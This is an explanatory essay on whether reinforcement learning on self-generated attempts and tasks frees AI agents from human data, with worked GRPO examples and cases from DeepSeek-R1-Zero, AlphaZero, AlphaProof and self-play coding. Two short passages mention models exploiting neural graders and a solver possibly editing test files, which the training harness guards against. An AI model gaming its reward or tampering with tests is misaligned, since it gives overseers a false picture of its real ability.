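# Whether reinforcement learning on self-generated data removes the training-data bottleneck for AI agents

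## The data shortage and the proposed way around it

Large language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by writing code, using software or searching the web. Agents also need examples of people doing such work, or tasks to practise on, and these are rarer than ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the scored attempts become training data that nobody had to write. Researchers disagree about whether this frees agents from human data or makes them depend on it in another way.

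### From text to agents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (pieces of words, averaging about 0.8 English words each) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the raw material as essentially the whole web or a massive portion of it, which developers clean before use. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including code and dialogue, but developers have not yet trained it to carry out tasks.

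Developers make an agent by putting a model inside a program called a harness, which passes the model a request, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. An agent fixing a bug might read some files, edit one, run the tests, see a failure and edit again. The agent's environment is everything it acts on, including the files and the operating system. A task consists of a starting state, an objective and a way to grade the result. An attempt, also known in papers as a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete try at a task, including every action and observation.

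In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from a mechanical check, such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer. Pretraining text contains the right answer at every token. A reward provides much less information, often only whether the whole attempt worked, but nobody has to demonstrate a solution.

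Developers use these methods in sequence. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with a trillion weights, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, then generating synthetic agent data on a large scale and using RL in real and synthetic environments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding agent data earlier, in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL.

"Running out of data" can mean a shortage of human text for pretraining, of recorded examples of people doing multi-step work, or of graded tasks in working environments. These run short for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

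### Human text

The usual reference point for text is a forecast from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when language models would use all of it.

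The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first published in 2022 and later updated, estimates the stock from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each figure, the paper estimates 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It then adjusts for text quality and repetition. A lot of web text adds little to a model's performance, so the paper counts only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates as usable. Training on the same text more than once can also improve a model. Earlier experiments found that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data, but the paper caps this at 5 times because the upper figures would require a very wasteful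 number of passes.

On the demand side the paper gives equal weight to two projections. One extends the past. Across about 80 language models published from 2010 to 2024, datasets grew roughly 2.4-fold a year, and the largest stood near 10 trillion tokens; four more years at that pace gives about 330 trillion. The other works from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of a computing budget calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of *C* operations therefore calls for a dataset of *D* tokens, where

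*D* = √(20*C* / 6).

A budget of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch AI expected by 2028, corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens of training text. Both estimates of when the stock runs out therefore fall within the same few years. It runs out sooner if developers train smaller models on more text than the efficient ratio, as they often do to make the models cheaper to run. Epoch AI forecast that developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they trained at five times the efficient ratio of text to model size, and by 2025 at a hundred times.

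Epoch AI made this forecast in 2024, after having to correct an earlier one. In 2022 it expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that repeating data in training does little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the estimate since 2024. Will DePue's essay *A Stargate for Data*, which calls for data collection on the scale of today's spending on computing, still uses the figure of 300 trillion tokens.

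Published dataset sizes remain well short of 300 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, with its largest model trained on 33 trillion. The 2.4-fold trend would put the biggest datasets of 2026 near 58 trillion. But the 300 trillion counts text again each time it is reused in training. The distinct text amounts to only 51 to 204 trillion tokens, or ten to forty per cent of 510 trillion, so the margin is smaller than it looks. Published sizes also do not show how much data the leading companies use, since the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had disclosed no figures that Villalobos and colleagues could count.

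Progress would not stop as soon as developers reached the limit. They could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset, which Epoch AI estimated would allow up to 100 times more computing before the gains level off. Paying people to write more is a poor remedy because of the cost. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The shortage can also slow progress long before the data runs out. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It says new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025.

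### Records of people at work

Even an unlimited web would have too few examples of how people do their work to train agents, because people mostly publish the results. For instance, Forethought notes that a dataset may contain many finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. DePue calls this missing material "the dark matter of the internet", meaning tacit knowledge and undocumented procedures that exist only inside organisations or in people's heads.

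A useful record of agent work also has to include the user's intent, the specifications of the tools, the reasoning behind decisions and a trace of what each call returned, according to *FABRIC* (2025), a paper on generating such records automatically. Annotators who write these by hand must know the software interfaces, supply arguments of the right type and check the responses, which is slow and error-prone. *FABRIC* calls manual collection at scale infeasible. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes suitable records as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments.

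Companies have gone to some lengths to get more training data. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, saying the models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Staff objected, and more than 1,500 signed a petition. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports, citing a memo seen by the BBC, that Meta then let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

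Agents may need fewer such records than these efforts suggest. *LIMI* (2025) trained a model on 78 carefully chosen examples of coding and research work. The model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of agent abilities, and beat models trained on datasets up to 128 times larger, or about 10,000 examples. The paper concludes that careful selection matters more than quantity. That may well be right for coding and research, but pretraining text covers those two fields unusually well, and 78 examples can be enough only for a model that already has most of the skill. The result is weak evidence about trades that the web barely covers.

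Models can also generate the records. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on pretraining a model from scratch, describes doing this on a large scale. Its developers collected 260,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared body of code, and turned 220,000 of them into tasks that a computer can run and grade. Small and medium-sized open-weight models then attempted the tasks under nine harnesses. Of about two million attempts, 1.1 million passed the filters. At roughly 91,000 tokens each, these provided more than 100 billion tokens of agent work without a human demonstrator, though this was only about one per cent of the text in the whole training run. The result shows that computing power can make up for a shortage of recorded work, provided that developers have tasks for the models to attempt.

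### Graded tasks in working environments

Unlike stored text, a training task has to work. The software must start, the instructions must match what the grader checks, and the grader must reject bad work and accept good work. In the pull-request pipeline, a task had to pass checks on policy, execution and meaning, and its tests had to fail on the original code and pass on the code with the programmer's fix.

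RL needs few human demonstrations because one task can yield many attempts. But it needs a large supply of tasks, and DePue thinks developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". The first wave of RL used gradable mathematics and coding problems that were already online. Human experts now write a large fraction of the hard tasks. Their work is part of an outside market for all kinds of data, which DePue estimates at roughly $7 billion a year.

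### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the prominent RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known argument that practice will take over from human data. They define an RL algorithm broadly, as one that learns to reach a goal by trial and error, whether it changes a model's weights or only adapts within a conversation.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that training on human text enabled a single model to write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, but it identifies two limits of human data. First, most of the high-quality sources that could improve a strong agent "have either already been, or soon will be consumed". Second, people have not yet written about new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, so a model that only imitates is unlikely to reach them, even with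 an endless supply of human text.

Silver and Sutton want to replace human data with data that improves as the agent does. Interaction with an environment provides this, because a better agent gets further, encounters harder situations and so produces more instructive attempts. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data does not, since a strong agent soon outgrows it. Their main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. From this they predict that experience will become the main way agents improve and will ultimately dwarf the human data used in today's systems.

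Silver and Sutton favour grounded rewards, which come from the environment. If an expert instead judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Grounded rewards could include exam results for a teaching assistant, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, and tensile strength for a program that designs materials. Games also provide such rewards, and AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Language models can handle a wide range of problems but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, and Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to do both.

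The proposal still involves people. If a user says "improve my fitness", the system has to translate that goal into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that picks and weighs these signals. The user's reported satisfaction would correct its choices over time, so that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". They add in a note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of that experience.

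The essay is a forecast with examples. Its claim that an agent's attempts improve as the agent does is hard to dispute, but its claim that rewards are abundant is much more doubtful. Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurable quantities, from profit to crop yields. Someone must connect a quantity to a task before it can serve as a reward, and it is useful only if it arrives soon enough for an agent to learn over many attempts. They concede part of this, noting that drug trials take time however good the design. DePue's dark matter raises a different difficulty, because an agent cannot practise a procedure that exists only in the heads of a firm's employees until somebody has built a version of it to practise on.

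Forethought takes a position between the two. Developers today get high-quality training material mostly from human experts and from software that humans built, but these sources can't supply material beyond the level of the best humans. To go past that level, AI would have to construct better material from scratch. Forethought expects this to be slower but feasible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

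### A test by five inputs

These disagreements are easier to assess after listing what RL consumes: attempts, tasks, environments, rewards and a capable starting model. RL on self-generated data removes the bottleneck only if none of these depends on scarce human input. Otherwise, it moves the bottleneck to whichever one does. The small amount of human guidance that Silver and Sutton allow for would not count against them if any user could give it, but it might hold up everything else if only a few specialists could.

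The pull-request pipeline shows how the test works, although its developers used the attempts for pretraining rather than RL. Only the attempts came entirely from models. The tasks began as changes that human programmers had written, and the environments came from those programmers' code. Agents helped write each task's tests, but checked them against the human fix. *No Second Run* treats a strong base model as a precondition for any self-improvement after pretraining, and its own base model took 10.5 trillion distinct tokens to build. Programmers leave behind many pull requests, but few other occupations keep comparable records.

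## How a model learns from its own attempts

Attempts are the easiest of the five inputs to get without people, because a model can produce as many as its developer will pay for. Most will be poor, particularly early in training, but RL still works because the training program only has to identify which attempts at the same task went better than others.

### One training step

The training program picks some tasks and runs the current model on each of them many times. The model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so one attempt might edit the right file and another the wrong one. The program converts the grader's scores into advantages, which are positive for attempts that scored higher than the others at the same task and negative for those that scored lower. It then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in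 the worse attempts less probable. The next step starts with new attempts from the updated model.

The mathematics behind the weight change is the policy gradient. In RL, a policy is whatever an agent uses to choose its actions, which here means the model. Let π(*o*) be the probability that the model produces attempt *o* at some task, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and let *r*(*o*) be the reward. The model's expected reward, summed over every possible attempt, is

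*J* = Σ π(*o*) *r*(*o*).

The program needs the gradient of *J*, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this comes to

∇*J* = E[ *r*(*o*) ∇log π(*o*) ],

where E is the average over attempts drawn from the model. Nobody can sum over every possible attempt, but a few dozen samples give an estimate of the average. The program can work out ∇log π for any attempt from the model's own probabilities, and it needs the reward only as a number. So nobody has to know how to solve the task, as long as something can score the result.

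Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. If every attempt at a task earns between 8 and 10 points, the formula pushes all of them up, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline, such as the usual score at that task, removes much of the noise without changing the average direction. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the model, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average score of the group of attempts. For *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

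*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token of the attempt gets the same advantage. This is crude, because a successful attempt may contain a blunder, and the update then reinforces the blunder too. Over many attempts the error tends to cancel, since a useless step turns up in failures as well as successes.

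GRPO also limits how far the model can move. The program compares each token's new probability with its probability before the update, and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a set range. Most versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The method has changed little since. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on models that use tools to do mathematics, omits the penalty but keeps the formula for the advantage. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's appeal is mainly that it needs less memory and tuning. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook-style account of these methods, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other algorithms, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other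 attempts at the same task.

### One success in 64

Suppose a model tries a task 64 times and succeeds once, and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is √(1/64 × 63/64), or about 0.124. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.016) / 0.124, which is about +7.9. Each failure gets (0 − 0.016) / 0.124, or about −0.13. The update pushes the model hard towards what it did in the success and slightly away from what it did in each of the 63 failures.

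With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on the share *p* of attempts in the group that succeed. Each successful attempt has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and each failed attempt has an advantage of −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
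| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative weight of tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. The absolute values of the advantages add up to about 16 in a group with one success and 64 in an evenly split group, so the first group carries about a quarter as much weight as the second. Without the division, it would carry about a sixteenth as much.

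If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from attempts the developer has paid for. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

If a model's pass rate on a task is *p*, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. That is about 73% at a pass rate of 2%, 47% at 1% and 6% at 0.1%. Reaching 73% at a pass rate of 0.1% would take about 1,300 attempts at each task.

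People who build training tasks use similar thresholds. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build RL environments. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible, so one founder would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

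The tasks that are useful for training change as the model learns. One interviewee described a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, in which practice on the easier tasks helps the model start solving the hardest. This works for tasks slightly beyond the model's ability, but if the model never solves any task in the set, it has no successful attempts to learn from. The developer then has to find easier tasks, perhaps by having a model write them, or raise the pass rate some other way.

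### Practice and imitation

The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a demonstration by raising the probability of each token in it, as in pretraining. This is equivalent to a policy-gradient update with an advantage of +1 for every token, applied to an attempt the model did not make.

Imitation can therefore work even when the model's pass rate is zero. It also needs no grader, and one good example is enough to produce an update. Barber and Denain report that fine-tuning is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get.

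Training on demonstrations requires someone to supply them, and they cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. An agent that edits the wrong file ends up in a situation that a competent programmer's demonstrations don't cover. In RL the agent makes its own mistakes, so it practices recovering from them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, adds that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them. A model that copies such solutions does not see those steps, although it may need them.

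### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The same paper contains the best-known test of practice without demonstrations. DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason before answering and to mark off the two parts with tags, but gave no advice on how to reason.

The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to using the tags. A program checked the result by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as graders for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

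Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 in all, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 in the last part of the run. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, although the reward was not based on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

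On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of the higher scores are above the average for human competitors.

DeepSeek had already made an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning and RL. Comparing the two shows where the practice helped. All scores are percentages.

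| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |

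The gains are large in mathematics, science questions and contest programming, which resemble the training questions. The difference is about one point on real software bugs. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company did little RL on software engineering because the tests take too long to run. R1-Zero was far worse at following instructions, which its reward hardly covered. The table does not isolate the effect of imitation, because the two models differ in more than their use of demonstrations. But it shows that a model can become very good at a kind of problem without copying solutions during this stage, and that the skill may not extend far beyond what the model practised.

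Memorised answers cannot explain much of the result, even if the test questions, or close variants, were on the web pages used for pretraining. To check this, DeepSeek tested the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after training. The model solved 75% of the problems.

### What people still supplied

R1-Zero needed no worked solutions at the RL stage, but three other things came from people.

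The largest was the text used to train the base model, 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as the reason the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. The model's starting score of 15.6% on the AIME is well above the floor of 2% to 3%, at least on average. With 16 attempts at each question, a model with a 2% pass rate would succeed at least once only 28% of the time.

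DeepSeek first tried RL on weaker models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw gains with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Size was probably not the only obstacle, because RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialised in mathematics. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version given ordinary instruction training. Researchers dispute whether RL adds abilities to a base model or draws out those it already has, but on either view the base model has to succeed sometimes for RL to work.

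People also supplied most of the questions. DeepSeek's training set had 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by a program. During RL, the model produced dozens of attempts at each question but no new questions.

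The third human contribution was the reference answers and tests. They determined which questions DeepSeek could use. For instance, it left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to check automatically.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek brought demonstrations back to make a usable product, DeepSeek-R1. The company collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct attempts, had annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. People checked the results. Training then alternated between fine-tuning and RL, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes stage by stage. The extra human input made the model much easier to use, and its score for following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. Its mathematics barely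 changed, with the AIME score going from 77.9% to 79.8%.

A model can learn by imitating a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL on its own attempts scored 47.0%. Imitating a better model can therefore take fewer resources and work better than RL on a model's own attempts. RL is most valuable for the best model in a field, which has no better model to imitate.

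### AlphaZero, which needed only the rules

Board games show what RL can do when the other inputs are very easy to obtain. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero.

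AlphaZero began with random weights. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program used the network to guide 800 simulated lines of play, and it then favoured the moves that the simulations had visited most. At the end of a game the rules gave a score *z* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training reduced the loss

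(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *s*ₐ log *p*ₐ,

plus a small term to keep the weights from growing too large. Here *v* is the predicted result, *p*ₐ is the network's probability for move *a*, and *s*ₐ is the probability that the search assigned to it. The network learned to predict who would win and to copy the choices of its own search. Because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the program had a slightly better player to imitate at every stage, and that player was itself.

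AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero, without seeing a human game, had discovered all twelve of the openings that people play most often.

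The rules of chess supply three of the five inputs: the environment, because they determine what each move does; the task, which is to win from the starting position; and the scoring of the result. Self-play supplies the fourth, a suitable level of difficulty. Both players use the same network, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, and every decisive game contains a win and a loss to learn from. Even a player that moves at random sometimes beats another random player, so AlphaZero did not need the fifth input, a capable starting model.

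A language model with random weights would be very unlikely to produce a correct answer by chance. If it chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be one in 10⁵⁰. DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's kind of search on language but abandoned it because text has far more possible continuations than chess and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough.

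### AlphaProof, which needed a start from people

Mathematics in a formal language is between these cases. It has a perfect grader, but no single starting position from which every problem follows. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. The agent proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and Lean carries it out or rejects it. The agent loses one point for each tactic, so a shorter proof earns a higher reward.

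AlphaProof's network was first pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned by imitation from about 300,000 single steps taken from human-written Lean proofs, which taught it Lean's syntax and gave it a rough sense of which tactics experts use. An agent that cannot write a valid tactic will never complete a proof, so training on human proofs got the network past the stage where every attempt fails.

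AlphaProof also needed problems, and people had formalised far too few. DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation could still be used for training, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could earn a reward for proving or disproving.

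The main RL stage took about 80,000 chip-days, the equivalent of running 4,000 chips for 20 days. By Silver and Sutton's count, AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from. The share of training problems that AlphaProof could settle rose throughout this stage, as did its scores on separate test problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was in the silver-medal range.

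Each of these solutions took two to three days, during which AlphaProof generated variants of the competition problem and practised on them. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Still, the case shows that a model may need little imitation when the grader is reliable. The human proofs made up a tiny part of what AlphaProof learned from, although it still depended on the much larger body of human mathematics in its pretraining text and problem set.

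### Software and the web

Computer work has no complete rulebook, but a program can check some of its results. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which uses GRPO to train a model to repair software. The model writes its own fixes, and a simple rule scores each one by comparing it with the known correct patch. SWE-RL solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that people have checked. This was the best result among medium-sized models at the time.

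We can't tell from that score alone how much RL contributed. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 42.0% on the same test after ordinary training. The reward is also narrower than running the tests, since a correct fix can look different from the programmer's. The design matters more here than the score because the reward requires only the programmer's finished patch, not a record of the files the programmer read or the ideas that failed.

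*DeepDiver* (2025) uses the same training loop, with GRPO, to train a model that searches the open internet. Each attempt includes the model's search queries and its final answer. It also includes text from the environment, such as search results or error messages. Developers normally leave that text out of the weight update because the model did not generate it.

This kind of training replaces human demonstrations. RL can work from just the finished results that people publish, because the model finds its own way to reach them. It still needs a base model, trained on human text, that sometimes succeeds, and tasks that can be graded reliably. A task also stops being useful for training once the model always passes it.

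## Models that set their own tasks

RL also uses up tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained mostly on human-written questions, and AlphaProof on human-written problems translated into Lean. AlphaZero did not need human-written tasks, because playing against itself gave it a suitable opponent at every stage. Researchers have tried to do something similar with language models by having a model write the tasks it then attempts.

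The usual design has two roles, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes a task, and a checking program confirms that the task is valid, for example by running its code. The solver then attempts the task several times, and a grader scores the attempts. The solver earns a reward for each success, as in ordinary RL. The proposer earns a reward when the solver succeeds at some attempts and fails at others, since the solver learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder tasks to keep earning its reward.

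### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to both set and solve tasks, using a Python interpreter to check the tasks and grade the answers. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs.

Let *s* be the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. The proposer's reward is

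*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1,

*r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver passes once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it passes seven times. It receives no reward for trivial or impossible tasks.

An invented example shows how the loop works. The prompt shows the proposer a few of its earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The model writes this function and chooses the input [4, 5, 2, 7, 1]:

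```python
def f(numbers):
    rest, total, totals = list(numbers), 0, []
    while rest:
        total += rest.pop(0)
        totals.append(total)
        if total % 3 == 0:
            rest.reverse()
    return totals
```

The function records a running total, but reverses the remaining numbers whenever the total is a multiple of three. Python runs it and returns [4, 9, 10, 17, 19]. The checker runs the function again to make sure the output stays the same, and confirms that it uses no package on a list of unsafe ones. The task is valid, so the checker stores it for later prompts.

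The solver receives the function and the input, and must work out the output without running the code. Suppose two of its eight attempts are correct, and several of the others fail to reverse the numbers, giving [4, 9, 11, 18, 19]. Each correct attempt receives a reward of 1 and each wrong one −0.5, while the proposer receives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The training program then updates the model in both roles. Once the solver handles reversals reliably, the proposer receives almost no reward for tasks like this one.

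The proposer did not have to produce the answer, because the interpreter computed it by running the program. Writing a program that does something complicated is much easier than predicting what it will do, and the method depends on that difference.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's score from 40.2% to 50.4%, an average that weights coding and mathematics tests equally. The best comparison model, which was trained on 57,000 selected mathematics problems, scored 48.6%. Zhao's model trained only on programs in this loop, but its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%.

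The headline comparison somewhat favors self-play. The 48.6% model started from a general-purpose base model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% from the same starting point. Most of the comparison models had also trained on just one of the two subjects the average covers. The best of them scored 45.8% in mathematics alone. The self-set puzzles seem to have been about as useful as thousands or tens of thousands of selected problems. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. This suggests that the loop relies heavily on what the model already knows.

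Zhao and colleagues also tested a version in which the model wrote tasks but received no training as a proposer. It averaged 45.4%, against 46.8% for the full method, so learning to propose contributed little. Removing the earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8%, possibly because the new tasks were less varied.

### Inserting and repairing bugs

Predicting the output of a short function is very different from a software agent's work. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the same loop to whole software projects. One model damages a project and then tries to repair it.

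The proposer starts in a container that holds a project's code and the software needed to run it. It explores the code and works out how to run the tests. It then removes or alters code in several files so that some tests fail, and deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the damage. A checking program confirms that the chosen tests passed on the original code, that enough of them fail on the damaged code, and that the weakened tests hide some of the failures. The program also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file does not make at least one failing test pass, the change to that file was not part of the bug, and the program rejects the task.

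The solver receives the damaged project and a list of the changes that would restore the tests. It earns +1 if all the tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise. Before the solver starts, the training program erases the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code. It also restores the test files before grading, in case the solver has edited them. A failed repair leaves the code broken in a new way, which the program can turn into another task.

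The proposer's reward follows the same idea as in Absolute Zero. The proposer receives −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs. For any other bug, it receives 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that repair the bug, so a bug repaired in one of eight attempts gives 0.775.

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a coding model with 32 billion parameters for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. They also trained the same model with ordinary RL on the same projects, using issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play version scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training.

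This is strong evidence that a model can replace people as a source of tasks, because the two runs used the same starting model, software and training settings. The benchmarks also describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. But 150 steps is too short to show whether self-play would keep its lead in a much longer run.

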